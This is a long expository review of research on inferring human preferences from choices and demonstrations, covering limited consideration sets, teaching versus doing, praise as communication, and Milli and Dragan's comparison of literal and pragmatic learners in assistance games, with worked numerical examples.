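Its estimates for rarely shown products were much less precise. The researchers also generated the selections with the same model of attention that they then fitted, so the experiment shows that the method can handle real preferences, but not that real attention follows that model.

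The distinction matters in Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug insurance programme, where more than 90 per cent of customers stay with their plan. Automatically moving them to a cheaper plan could help if they stay because they never look at other plans, but it is pointless if they stay because switching is a burden, as they will opt out. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimate that moving everyone would bring almost no benefit on average, but that moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large benefits.

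A robot could use the same idea with something other than money, such as the length of a detour, as long as the person's response to it meets the same assumptions.

### Learning tastes from a list that is too short

A designer who only wants to know a person's tastes may not need to recover the whole consideration set. Under the Boltzmann rule, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Daniel McFadden used this property in 1978 to estimate tastes from part of a choice set. If every option in a list S was really in the choice set C, then among the choices that fall within S,

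P(c | r, C, c in S) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs only over S. The options outside S have cancelled out.

The earlier commuter, who wants speed, values the train at 1, the bus at 0.5 and walking at 0, again with β = 4. A robot that lists only the bus and walking has to ignore the 87 per cent of journeys made by train. On the remaining journeys, the commuter takes the bus 88 per cent of the time, just as they would if there were no trains. With enough journeys, the robot's estimate of how much speed matters will approach the correct value of 4.

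Now suppose the commuter can only take the bus or walk, but the robot also lists the train as an option. The commuter again takes the bus on 88 per cent of journeys, but the robot treats every journey as one on which they turned down the train. Its estimate approaches −0.36, which would mean the commuter slightly prefers slow journeys, and more data only make the robot more certain of this.

Crawford and colleagues describe the error as leaving out a term. This term depends on the probability that the person would pick one of their real options if they could choose from the robot's whole list. The more attractive the options the person didn't really have, the lower this probability is and the larger the error is likely to be.

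Estimating tastes from a partial list works under three conditions:

1. Given the true choice set and the observed part of each option's reward, the unobserved parts are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution. This produces the Boltzmann rule, and it rules out cases where those unobserved tastes determine which options a person has.
2. The list contains the option the person chose, and every other option on it was also in the true choice set.
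3. The designer would have used the same list whichever of its options the person had chosen.

Crawford and colleagues state the first two conditions explicitly, and the formula also needs the third. A robot that compares each demonstration with something clumsier breaks the third condition, so it wrongly infers that indifferent users took care, even when every option it lists is real.

The result also applies only to estimates from many choices. A robot that learns from one choice, such as the commuter's bus trip taken out of habit, can still be misled if its list is too short. People who treat near-identical options as one, as the participants choosing between routes apparently did, do not follow the Boltzmann rule, so the result does not hold for them.

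Crawford and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each made ten choices from up to five options. When 30 per cent of the people were missing one option, a model in which everyone had all five underestimated the weight people gave to the options' single feature by 26 per cent. The underestimate was 57 per cent when that group was missing three options. Limiting each person's options in the model to those they had chosen at least once reduced the error to less than 1 per cent in both cases.

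That list is safe only if a person's options stay the same over time. It meets the third condition only approximately, because different choices would have produced a different list. It also gives no information about people who always choose the same thing.

### What comes to mind depends on taste

Many of these methods assume that what people consider is unrelated to their hidden tastes. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl need this assumption for their main results, as do the methods in Crawford and colleagues' survey. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) points out that even studies of limited attention usually assume that menus are unrelated to tastes.

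Psychological evidence suggests that what people consider often depends on their tastes. In the experiments by Morris, Phillips and colleagues described earlier, people mostly thought of options that had usually been good. Someone who dislikes fish will therefore rarely think of it and rarely choose it.

However, the same experiments suggest a way to separate what people considered from what they wanted. The restrictions on what participants could eat after dental surgery affected their final choices but seem to have had little effect on which foods came to mind. Economists look for changes like this, which alter what people want but not what they consider. A robot could compare someone's choices in normal and unusual circumstances, assuming that the person considered roughly the same options in both. But people with more time than the participants had might search for options that suit the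 circumstances.

### Changing the situation, or asking

An economist often has to wait for a product to sell out or a price to change, but a robot can put both packs of peanuts on the counter and ask which one the shopper wants. In the original example, the robot wrongly assumed the shopper had seen both packs, and its belief that the shopper likes flashiness rose to 0.89. If the shopper now picks the cheap pack, that belief falls to 0.14. One question largely corrects the error because both packs are now certain to be in the choice set.

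The robot still has to recognise when to ask. A robot that asks only when it is uncertain may ask too rarely, because a wrong list of the person's options can make it overconfident.

The shopper's answer shows what they prefer now, but not whether they noticed the cheap pack earlier. To reinterpret past purchases, the robot could ask what they had noticed, as researchers do in some surveys, or watch where people look. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl caution that eye-tracking is only indirect evidence of what people considered, since someone can look at a product without considering it.

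Merker and colleagues face the same problem with features instead of options. Their robot asks for demonstrations that address a neglected feature. In their model, a feature's influence on behaviour is the product of how much the person values it and how carefully they attend to it. If either is zero, the feature has no influence, so demonstrations don't show whether the person was indifferent to the feature or didn't attend to it.

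A study with 12 people tested requests for new demonstrations, which participants gave by guiding a robot arm carrying a mug. The robot gave no guidance in one condition, first showed what it had learned in another, and named the feature it was uncertain about in the third. The researchers scored the learned reward by the trajectories it selected, on a scale covering the full range of the test trajectories. The score fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed what it had learned, but rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature.

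However, the learning method assumed that the person had concentrated on a feature only when the robot had named it. When the researchers applied this assumption in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Without this assumption, even the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered the score, by 0.017. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from knowing what people were attending to rather than from better demonstrations. The study also could not test whether asking reveals if a person is indifferent to a feature or just not attending to it, because the researchers had told participants that all four features mattered.

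The explanations changed what people demonstrated. Most participants said they had emphasised the feature the robot named, and their demonstrations varied more on the other features, which suggests they paid less attention to those. A robot that treated these as ordinary demonstrations could conclude that the person cared less about the features it had not named.

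## Do people act differently when they know a learner is watching?

People adjust their behaviour when they know that somebody will learn from it, even if the learner doesn't tell them what it is unsure about. A cook might wash their hands in full view after handling raw chicken, so that a beginner notices. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Showing versus doing* to distinguish doing a task from showing someone how to do it. They measured the difference in two experiments, and Milli and Dragan later tested robot learners on the data from the second.

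### A model of showing

Ho and colleagues build up their model of a pedagogic demonstrator in three steps:

1. **Doing.** A literal demonstrator picks each action by the Boltzmann rule, according to the reward it leads to in the long run. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions.
2. **Observing.** An observer sees the trajectory ξ and applies Bayes' theorem, assuming that the person was just doing the task. This gives P(r | ξ), the observer's belief in each reward function r.
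3. **Showing.** A pedagogic demonstrator who knows that r is the true reward function favours trajectories that would lead this observer to believe in r:

P(ξ | r) = P_observer(r | ξ)^α / Σ P_observer(r | ξ′)^α

The sum runs over all the trajectories the demonstrator considers. At α = 0 they choose at random, and as α grows they pick the most informative trajectory more often.

Milli and Dragan's lawn example illustrates this (the numbers are ours). Someone who thinks walking on the grass is fine is equally likely to cross it or keep to the pavement, while someone who thinks it is off limits keeps to the pavement 98 per cent of the time. The observer initially considers the two beliefs equally likely.

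| Route | Doing, if grass is fine | Doing, if grass is off limits | Observer's belief that grass is fine | Showing that grass is fine, α = 1 | Showing that grass is fine, α = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Across the grass | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Along the pavement | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Both routes suit a person who doesn't mind the grass, but only one of them tells the observer so.

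This version of the model leaves out the reward of the demonstration itself. At α = 1, a teacher who thinks the grass is off limits would cross it about 5 per cent of the time, more often than someone who is just walking. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) corrects this by having the demonstrator plan both to do the task well and to change what the observer believes.

### Routes that give the goal away

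In the first experiment, 60 people recruited online moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group knew which goal held the reward and earned a bonus for reaching it. The other group had to show a partner where the reward was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner then did.

For two of the goals, the model predicts that a teacher will avoid a route that could also lead somewhere else. For example, going right and then up to the top right corner looks at first like a trip to the bottom right. Ho and colleagues counted how often people took the clearer route in three trials per goal. People who were showing the task averaged 1.82, and people who were just doing it averaged 1.05. The showing group chose the clearer route more often even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway.

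For the third goal, the model predicts no difference between the groups, but people who were showing swerved more on the way there. The researchers suggest that a swerve makes the final move towards the goal look more deliberate.

People in the showing group knew that someone would watch, and they were also paid to teach. We therefore can't tell from this experiment what people do when they know a learner is watching but have no particular reason to help it. The second experiment has the same limitation.

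### Eight possible reward functions

The second experiment used a grid of coloured squares. A yellow goal was worth 10 points and white squares were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan squares could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were eight possible reward functions.

Sixty people took part online, and the researchers dropped two because of missing data. Everyone first practised working out which colours were safe and applying this in a new grid. They then learned which colours were safe in each of the eight cases and crossed the grid again. One group earned 2 cents for each point they scored. The other group was paid at the same rate, plus a bonus for the points a learner would score in a different grid after watching them.

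People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing made detours through several safe colours, stayed on safe coloured squares when they could have used white ones, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met.

| Measure | Doing | Showing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured squares, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
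| Average number of returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

Looping makes sense because the observer in the model multiplies the probabilities of all the actions. Suppose a step onto an orange square is three times as likely if orange is safe as if it is dangerous, and the steps back give the observer no information. One step onto orange then raises the observer's belief that orange is safe from 0.50 to 0.75, and three raise it to 0.96.

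Looping also lost people no points, since safe squares and extra steps carried no penalty, so the two groups earned about the same in the grid. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues tested whether people would still go out of their way to teach when it could lose them points. Each step now took away 1 point and each red square took away 10. People moving from a green square had a 75% chance of jumping two squares instead of one if the green squares were "strong", and a 25% chance if they were "weak". Of the 80 participants, 41 had to show a partner which kind the green squares were.

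These 41 jumped more often, and the odds that a jump risked landing on red were about 2.7 times as high. Even a failed risky jump shows that the demonstrator expected to clear the red square, but only to an observer who thinks about what the demonstrator was trying to do. The researchers also simulated teachers who thought that observers only watched how far each jump went. These simulated teachers jumped more than people who were just doing the task, but did not take more risks. The real participants apparently relied on their partners to read their intentions.

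### What observers gain

A standard algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning recovered the colour rewards more accurately from the showing group's routes than from the doing group's, even though it assumed everyone was just doing the task. The same researchers then studied what human observers gain, first in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (2018) and later at greater length in *Communication in Action*.

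They showed new participants the routes from the colour experiment and asked which colours were safe. They told half of these observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate, whether or not this was true, and told the other half nothing. Seeing a route from the showing group multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, while being told that the demonstrator was communicating multiplied them by only 1.14. But the two had about the same effect on the observers' confidence.

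The researchers found no sign that the message about the demonstrator affected people differently for the two kinds of route. People who wrongly believed they were watching a teacher therefore also seem to have become more confident, though apparently not less accurate.

In the jumping task, 320 observers judged whether the green squares were strong or weak. Demonstrations from the showing group more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, but telling observers that the demonstrator was communicating made no difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that interpretation could add little because there were only two possible answers. In both tasks, most of the benefit came from the demonstrator's behavior, and telling observers its purpose added little or nothing.

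### How people recognise that someone is teaching

Young children can learn more from an action when an adult marks it as a lesson. In an experiment by Butler and Markman (2012), which Ho and colleagues use to test their model, an adult tidying up put a block on some paper clips, and the clips stuck to it. The children then got similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds tried harder to pick up clips with them if the adult had first said "Look, watch this." If the adult gave no such cue, it made no detectable difference whether they had put the block there on purpose or dropped it by accident. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

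Infants may consider a person's options and intentions together. Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013) had an adult switch on a light by touching it with their head, either with their hands free or while holding a blanket around themselves. When the adult had first called the infant by name, more infants copied the head movement if the adult's hands had been free. When the adult ignored the infant, there was no detectable difference. An adult with free hands could easily have used them to press the light, while one holding a blanket had few other options. The model reproduces this result because an observer who thinks the adult is teaching draws a stronger conclusion from the odd choice.

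Without such an announcement, people can look for clues in the movement itself. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that people tend to see movements as communicative if they are repetitive and unlikely to serve an outside goal. Looping between two safe colours is an example, because it is a very inefficient way to reach the yellow square.

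An inefficient route is not very strong evidence that someone is teaching, at least for a model. Ho and colleagues simulated an observer that had to judge from each demonstrator's route whether they were teaching. Its belief that they were teaching was on average 9 percentage points higher for the showing group than for the doing group in the colour grid, and 17 points higher in the jumping task. Inefficiency can also have other causes. The user who spills the coffee moves the cup inefficiently without meaning to teach anything, so an observer who treated every odd movement as a lesson would misread them.

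### Praise as a message

People who teach with rewards and punishments also seem to expect the learner to work out what they mean. The usual alternative, from research on conditioning, is that praise and scolding are incentives, and the learner simply tries to collect as much praise as it can. The two accounts often predict the same behaviour, but *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) presents a task in which their predictions differ.

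A virtual dog has to walk along a path of four steps into a house without entering the garden. Suppose its owner gives it 0.5 for every step onto a path square, in either direction, and 1 for entering the house, which ends the session. (These numbers are ours.) A standard reinforcement learner maximises total reward, and we assume it values each reward at 90 per cent of one received a step earlier. Going straight to the house earns

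0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + 0.729 ≈ 2.08

while pacing up and down the path for ever earns 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. The learner therefore never goes in. A sequence like this, which returns to its starting point at a profit, is called a positive reward cycle.

Praising only steps in the right direction may not solve the problem. The dog can leave the path, be scolded twice in the garden, and then be praised for coming out again at the start. In one experiment, 39 people rated isolated steps by 24 different dogs on a scale from −1 for a shock to 1 for treats. Their ratings for this six-step loop added up to 1.20 on average. By the participants' own judgements of what a dog would enjoy, 36 of the 39 had created at least one positive reward cycle. The result hardly changed in a further experiment with purely physical or purely verbal feedback.

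A learner that uses Bayes' theorem to infer which behaviour the owner is trying to teach treats praise for a step as evidence that the step was right. It therefore gains nothing by repeating the loop to collect the same praise again. Jeon and colleagues' framework also treats reward and punishment as evidence of what the person wants.

Ho and colleagues then ran three experiments, each with 180 participants, in which people trained a virtual dog or child over ten sessions. The dog or child was controlled by one of six programs, four of which maximised reward and two of which interpreted feedback as a message. People managed to keep all six on the path, but they were more successful at teaching the whole task to the two that interpreted feedback as a message. The other four tended to stay on the path and collect praise. All six could learn the whole task from simulated teachers that gave a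 large reward for entering the house and none for the steps before it.

People did not give less praise to the learners that were exploiting it. In one experiment, they gave slightly more to programs that planned ahead, which are especially good at finding such loops. They did praise a dog less when it was doing well. After a preprogrammed dog had performed perfectly for seven days, the six-step loop no longer earned clearly more than zero, but people still praised the individual steps.

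People seem to think about punishment in a similar way. According to *Punishment*, they expect a punishment that carries a message but leaves the offender no worse off to be as effective as one that makes the offender worse off. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) had already designed learning algorithms that interpret feedback as a message whose meaning depends on the trainer's strategy. With some trainers, these algorithms can learn even from getting no feedback.

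Praise need not be an arbitrary signal. Ho and colleagues point out that a treat probably means "right" partly because it is pleasant, and that people may mix the two strategies. The participants knew they were teaching virtual learners, and the study does not establish how real dogs and children interpret praise.

### How closely real teachers follow the model

The model of showing describes groups of teachers better than individual teachers. Milli and Dragan tested whether a model of doing or a model of showing better fit each participant in the colour experiment. The doing model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the people who were just doing the task, but the showing model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of those trying to teach. Roughly three in ten would-be teachers therefore behaved more like people with no learner in mind.

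Many of the rest seem to have mixed the two. Milli and Dragan tried a model in which a teacher picks each action from the showing model with some probability and otherwise from the doing model. A probability of 0.5 fit the whole group best. Adding as little as 1 per cent of one model to the other improved the fit a great deal, presumably because each model alone gives almost no probability to some of people's actions. The best probability varied widely between individuals, from nearly pure teaching to nearly pure doing.

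In the original fits by Ho and colleagues, the value of α that best described the showing group also varied, from 1 to 20, across the eight reward functions, so even the same people may not be equally deliberate in every lesson.

A model without a teaching goal is not always the best description of people who have not been asked to teach. In the jumping task, adding a teaching goal improved the model's fit to the doing group slightly, though far less than it did for the showing group. A designer therefore can't be sure how someone will demonstrate a task just from knowing whether they were asked to teach.

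## If a learner cannot tell doing from teaching, which should it assume?

A learner that doesn't know a person's intention can mistake a teacher for someone who is just doing the task, or the reverse. Milli and Dragan proved that, under fairly general conditions, a learner does at least as well making the first mistake as making the second. They then tested both kinds of learner on the routes from the colour experiment. The learner that assumed people were just doing the task did at least as well as the one that assumed they were teaching, even when people were trying to teach.

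The proof is sound, but which learner a designer should build also depends on how many people teach, and on how much worse the learner performs when it makes each mistake than when it reads the same person correctly.

### Four roles

Milli and Dragan define two kinds of person and two kinds of learner, each in terms of the one before:

1. A literal demonstrator picks behaviour for the reward it earns.
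2. A literal learner applies Bayes' theorem on the assumption that the person is a literal demonstrator.
3. A pedagogic demonstrator, or teacher, picks behaviour that will lead a literal learner to the right conclusion.
4. A pragmatic learner applies Bayes' theorem on the assumption that the person is a teacher.

The list could continue with a teacher who plans for a pragmatic learner and a learner who expects such a teacher. In theory, the person and the learner do better the further along this list they both are, which is why several earlier papers proposed building pragmatic robots. But the pragmatic learner's advantage depends on the person being a teacher. If the person is just doing the task, a pragmatic learner infers too much from their actions. A literal learner makes the opposite mistake when it watches a teacher.

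### The ranking and its proof

Milli and Dragan treat learning from demonstrations as an assistance game, in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. The person first gives a demonstration. The robot then either acts, and both receive the reward it earns, or guesses the reward function, and both receive a score for the guess's accuracy.

Let U be the average payoff, H₀ the literal demonstrator, H₁ the teacher, R₀ the literal learner and R₁ the pragmatic learner. The ranking is

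U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because no learner does better with a teacher than the pragmatic learner.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because a literal learner does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal demonstrator.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because no learner does better with a literal demonstrator than the literal learner.

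The two mismatched pairs are U(H₁, R₀), where the learner is literal, and U(H₀, R₁), where it is pragmatic. The chain ranks the first above the second. The argument doesn't depend on the task, so it applies equally to lawns, grids and robot arms. It also holds for any two neighbouring levels further up the list.

Milli and Dragan write that a pragmatic learner with a literal person will "always do worse" than a literal learner with a teacher. Their proof shows only that the first pairing never does better, because every inequality allows a tie.

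### What the proof assumes

The ranking depends on three assumptions. One is that the payoff is shared, so the person wants the robot to succeed by the same measure the robot uses. This assumption fails if, for example, the person cares about saving time but the robot's score doesn't include time.

Another assumption is that each learner makes a best response, meaning that no other way of learning would get a higher payoff with the kind of person it expects. To do this, the learner must have an exactly correct model of that kind of person and a correct prior, and must use the resulting beliefs correctly. For example, if the payoff is the accuracy of a single guess, the learner should name the most probable reward function.

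Milli and Dragan consider it unrealistic to expect people to find the single most informative demonstration every time, so they make the weaker assumption that a teacher makes an improving response, which means doing no worse with a literal learner than a literal demonstrator would. The teacher can be irrational to any degree as long as this condition holds.

Even some standard models of teaching fail this weaker test. Suppose that people who are just walking cross a lawn 99 per cent of the time if it is open to walkers, and keep to the pavement 99 per cent of the time if it is not. A literal learner who starts with even odds then gives the truth a probability of 0.99 after nearly every walk. If a teacher instead chooses the route by the Boltzmann rule, with the learner's belief in the truth as the reward and β = 1, the route that points to the truth has a reward of 0.99 and the other has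 a reward of 0.01. The teacher takes the first route only 73 per cent of the time, so the learner would do better to watch an ordinary walker unless β exceeds about 4.7.

Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, found the same problem in the rational speech acts model when speakers and listeners reason about each other over several rounds. They proved that each round improves the sum of the listener's understanding and the randomness of the speaker's choices. The listener's understanding can therefore get worse, although other researchers had supposed that each round would improve it or at least do no harm. In a simulation with three meanings and three words, understanding fell when the speaker favoured effective words only weakly and rose when the speaker favoured them a little more strongly.

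### The lawn in numbers

Milli and Dragan illustrate the four pairs with a person who stays on the pavement beside a lawn. We can add numbers to their example by assuming that walking on the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. Nobody crosses the grass when it is forbidden. When it is allowed, a literal person crosses it half the time and a teacher always does.

If someone crosses the grass, both learners' belief that it is allowed rises to 1. If the person keeps to the pavement, the literal learner's belief falls from 1/2 to 1/3, because it assumes that a literal person would do this half the time if the grass were allowed and always if it were forbidden. The pragmatic learner's belief falls to 0, because it assumes that a teacher would have crossed if that were allowed.

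We can score each learner by the squared difference between its belief and the truth, where the truth is 1 if the grass is allowed and 0 if it is forbidden. Lower scores are better.

| Learner | Person | Error if grass is allowed | Error if grass is forbidden | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pragmatic | Teacher | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Literal | Teacher | 0 | 1/9 | 1/18 |
| Literal | Literal | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1/6 |
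| Pragmatic | Literal | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

The averages follow the order the theorem predicts. When a literal person is allowed to use the grass but happens to take the pavement, the pragmatic learner wrongly becomes certain that the grass is banned. With a teacher, the literal learner errs only by remaining unsure about a real ban.

However, the learner's assumption explains less than half of the gap between the two mismatches. Their average errors, 1/18 and 1/4, differ by 7/36. Of this, 4/36 arises because a teacher gives better evidence than a literal person, even to a literal learner. The remaining 3/36 is the added error from reading a literal person as a teacher.

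Milli and Dragan suggest that designers might do better to help people teach than to build pragmatic robots, and the lawn example supports this. When a literal person starts teaching, the literal learner's error falls by 1/9. Switching to a pragmatic learner then lowers the error by another 1/18, half as much, but gives the worst of the four results if the person is not teaching.

### Choosing a learner without knowing the person

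A designer can choose the learner but usually not the person, so the useful comparison is between two learners watching the same person, or the same mixture of people. The ranking instead compares a literal learner watching a teacher with a pragmatic learner watching a literal person.

If a designer wants to avoid the worst outcome, the ranking favors the literal learner. Both learners do worst with a literal person, and in that case the literal learner does at least as well as the pragmatic one. The literal learner's results also vary less, since both lie between the pragmatic learner's best and worst results.

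A designer who cares about average performance needs to know how many people teach. Let p be the share of teachers, G the amount that pragmatic reading gains with a teacher, and L the amount it loses with a literal person:

G = U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀)

L = U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁)

Pragmatic reading pays when

p · G > (1 − p) · L, or equivalently p > L / (G + L)

On the lawn, G is 1/18 and L is 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12. The break-even share is (1/12) / (1/18 + 1/12), or 60 per cent. If more than 60 per cent of the people a robot watches are teachers, the pragmatic learner has the lower average error.

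The theorem shows that neither G nor L is negative, but not which is larger. Suppose the robot later has to decide whether to cross the lawn itself. It scores 0 for staying off the grass, 3 for crossing allowed grass and −1 for crossing forbidden grass. After seeing someone keep to the pavement, a pragmatic learner will stay off the grass. A literal learner will cross, because a one-in-three chance of scoring 3 outweighs a two-in-three chance of losing 1.

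| Learner | Person | Average earnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pragmatic | Teacher | 1.5 |
| Literal | Teacher | 1 |
| Literal | Literal | 1 |
| Pragmatic | Literal | 0.75 |

The ranking still holds, with a tie in the middle. But the literal learner now loses 0.5 by misreading a teacher, while the pragmatic learner loses only 0.25 by misreading a literal person. The pragmatic learner therefore does better on average when more than a third of people are teachers. If crossing allowed grass earned 10 instead of 3, wrongly inferring a ban would lose more reward, and that threshold would rise to 80 per cent. If crossing earned only 1, both learners would stay off the grass after seeing someone keep to the pavement, so it would not matter which was used.

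So "literal learners are more robust" can mean two things. Milli and Dragan proved that when a literal learner misreads a person, the outcome is at least as good as when a pragmatic learner does. They did not prove that the literal learner loses less than the pragmatic learner, when each is compared with reading the same person correctly. In the example with earnings, the literal learner loses twice as much.

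### More than one walk

All these figures are for a robot that sees a single walk. The case for the literal learner can become much stronger if the robot sees more walks.

Suppose everyone slips occasionally, and both learners allow for this. People cross forbidden grass on 2 per cent of walks, and a teacher forgets to cross allowed grass 2 per cent of the time. A literal person still crosses allowed grass on half of walks. For one walk, these slips barely change the break-even share.

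Suppose a literal person takes ten walks beside a lawn they may use, and crosses it on five of them. For the literal learner, each crossing is 25 times as likely if the grass is allowed, and each walk on the pavement is about half as likely, so it ends up almost certain that the grass is allowed. For the pragmatic learner, each crossing is 49 times as likely if the grass is allowed, but each walk on the pavement is 49 times as likely if the grass is forbidden. The five crossings and five pavement walks cancel out, so its belief that the grass is allowed is still 0.50.

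If the person crosses the grass on four of ten walks instead of five, the pragmatic learner's belief that crossing is allowed falls to 0.0004, even though it saw all four crossings. A literal person crosses four times or fewer in ten walks 38 per cent of the time. The literal learner has no comparable problem with teachers, because it only infers too little from each walk, and more walks make up for that. After ten walks, the pragmatic learner has the lower average squared error only if about 98 per cent of people are teachers.

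This depends on the literal person choosing a route afresh each time. Someone who always takes the pavement out of habit would mislead both learners, and more walks would make both more confident in their mistake.

### The test on human demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the learners on routes from real people, which Ho and colleagues had collected in the colour experiment. The data contain 464 routes, eight from each of 58 people.

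Both learners begin by considering all eight possible reward functions equally likely. The literal learner expects people to care only about their own points. The pragmatic learner expects them to maximise a modified reward:

r′ = r + κ · (b_after − b_before)

Here r is the number of points for a step, b is a literal learner's belief in the true reward function before and after that step, and κ measures how much the person cares about teaching. After watching a route, each learner picks the reward function to which it assigns the highest probability. Its score is the share of routes for which it picks correctly. Random guessing would score one in eight.

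| Place | Order the theorem predicts | Order with real people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Pragmatic learner, teacher | Literal learner, person trying to teach |
| 2 | Literal learner, teacher | Pragmatic learner, person trying to teach |
| 3 | Literal learner, literal person | Literal learner, person doing the task |
| 4 | Pragmatic learner, literal person | Pragmatic learner, person doing the task |

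As predicted for the theorem's central comparison, the pragmatic learner was significantly less accurate with people who were just doing the task than the literal learner was with people who were trying to teach. Surprisingly, the literal learner did slightly better than the pragmatic one even with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan do not report whether the two learners differed significantly with people who were just doing the task.

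If we accept the order as it stands, G is negative and pragmatic reading isn't worthwhile, whatever the share of teachers. Milli and Dragan draw this conclusion and say the robot should be literal whichever kind of person it faces. The data support only a weaker conclusion, because they show no benefit from pragmatic reading but can't exclude a small one.

### Why the order changed

When Milli and Dragan replaced the real participants with simulated ones who followed the two models exactly, the pragmatic learner did better with teachers, as the theorem implies. So the reversal must come from differences between real teachers and the model of a teacher.

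The assumption that failed was that a pragmatic learner is the best response to people who are teaching. It is the best learner for the teachers it expects, but the actual teachers differed somewhat from those. The assumption about the person seems to have held, since the literal learner was more accurate with people who were trying to teach than with people who were only doing the task, as was the standard algorithm that Ho and colleagues had tried.

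In the lawn example, we can calculate how far real teachers can depart from the model before the pragmatic learner loses its advantage. Suppose teachers cross allowed grass on a fraction t of walks, while the pragmatic learner still expects them to cross it every time. After one walk, the pragmatic learner's average error is (1 − t)/2, and the literal learner's is 2(1 − t)/9 + 1/18. These are equal at t = 0.8, so the advantage disappears when teachers fail to cross allowed grass one time in five. A group in which 60 per cent are perfect teachers and the rest are literal also crosses allowed grass 80 per cent of the time, which is why the break-even share was 60 per cent.

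Suppose three in ten would-be teachers on the lawn acted literally, about the proportion in the colour experiment. Then t would be 0.85, and the pragmatic learner would stay slightly ahead, with an error of 0.075 against the literal learner's 0.089. Milli and Dragan likewise found that mixing literal behaviour into the simulated teaching made the pragmatic learner less accurate, but not by enough to explain its result with real people. They conclude that people also depart from the model in unidentified ways, and that the literal learner is more robust to those departures. They consider this a stronger reason to prefer the literal learner than the theorem, which concerns only whether people teach.

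### How far one gridworld goes

The experiment shows that a pragmatic learner can lose its advantage with real teachers, even when the psychologists who designed its model of teaching had seen the same data. Pragmatic reading is therefore not always safe when people intend to teach. We can't infer how often the advantage disappears, because all the routes come from a small group of online participants and a single grid with eight possible reward functions.

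The result may also depend on the models' settings. Milli and Dragan took theirs from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, where Ho and colleagues chose values that made the simulated routes look like people's. With those values, simulated people who are just doing the task choose with a β of 12.5, but the literal observer expects a β of only 0.33. Ghosal and colleagues found that assuming too low a β is usually safer than assuming one that is too high, so part of the literal learner's success may come from expecting people to be unreliable rather than from expecting them to be literal. Varying β separately for each learner would help test this.

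A different analysis of the same routes is more favourable to pragmatic reading. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues ran their own literal and pragmatic observers on the routes and measured the average probability each observer gave to the right answer for each colour. They report that the overall pattern resembled that of human observers, who did slightly better when told that the demonstrator was communicating.

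Milli and Dragan's measure counts a guess as right only if it gets all three colours right, and it does not reflect the learner's confidence. On the lawn, the two learners would score the same, because both would guess "allowed" after a crossing and "forbidden" after a walk on the pavement, and the pragmatic learner's false certainty would not lower its score. The pragmatic learner's lower score on the human routes therefore means that its best guess was wrong more often. A measure that penalised misplaced confidence might have put it further behind.

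Neither measure captures how much control a person has over the robot. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot responds more to what a person does, even if its model of that person is inaccurate.

The participants in the colour experiment also believed they were teaching another person, and people may teach a robot differently. Because the researchers decided who would teach, the experiment cannot show the share of teachers that the break-even rule requires.

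## When does it pay to read actions as messages?

A pragmatic learner misreads people who are not trying to teach, but in some tasks nothing a person does can change a literal learner's estimate of what they want. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac based their reply to Milli and Dragan on such a task, where a person could signal what they want without giving anything up, but a literal robot would ignore the signal. Their argument comes from research on assistance games, in which a person and a robot often do best if the person's actions also serve as messages.

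### Why an expert is not the best teacher

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed assistance games as a model of how a robot could learn what a person wants. These games don't reward teaching itself, but the person and the robot share a reward, so both will earn more if the robot understands the person's goal.

In their main example, a person needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

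Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If the person ignored the robot, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that took this choice literally would infer only that θ is below 0.5, act on the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person made one of each instead, their own items would be worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

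The best strategy is to make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). People who understand a literal robot therefore have a reason to stop acting the way it models them, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to expect this from experienced users. The gain here is small, though. We calculate that teaching raises the average total from 69 to about 69.3 if every θ is equally likely.

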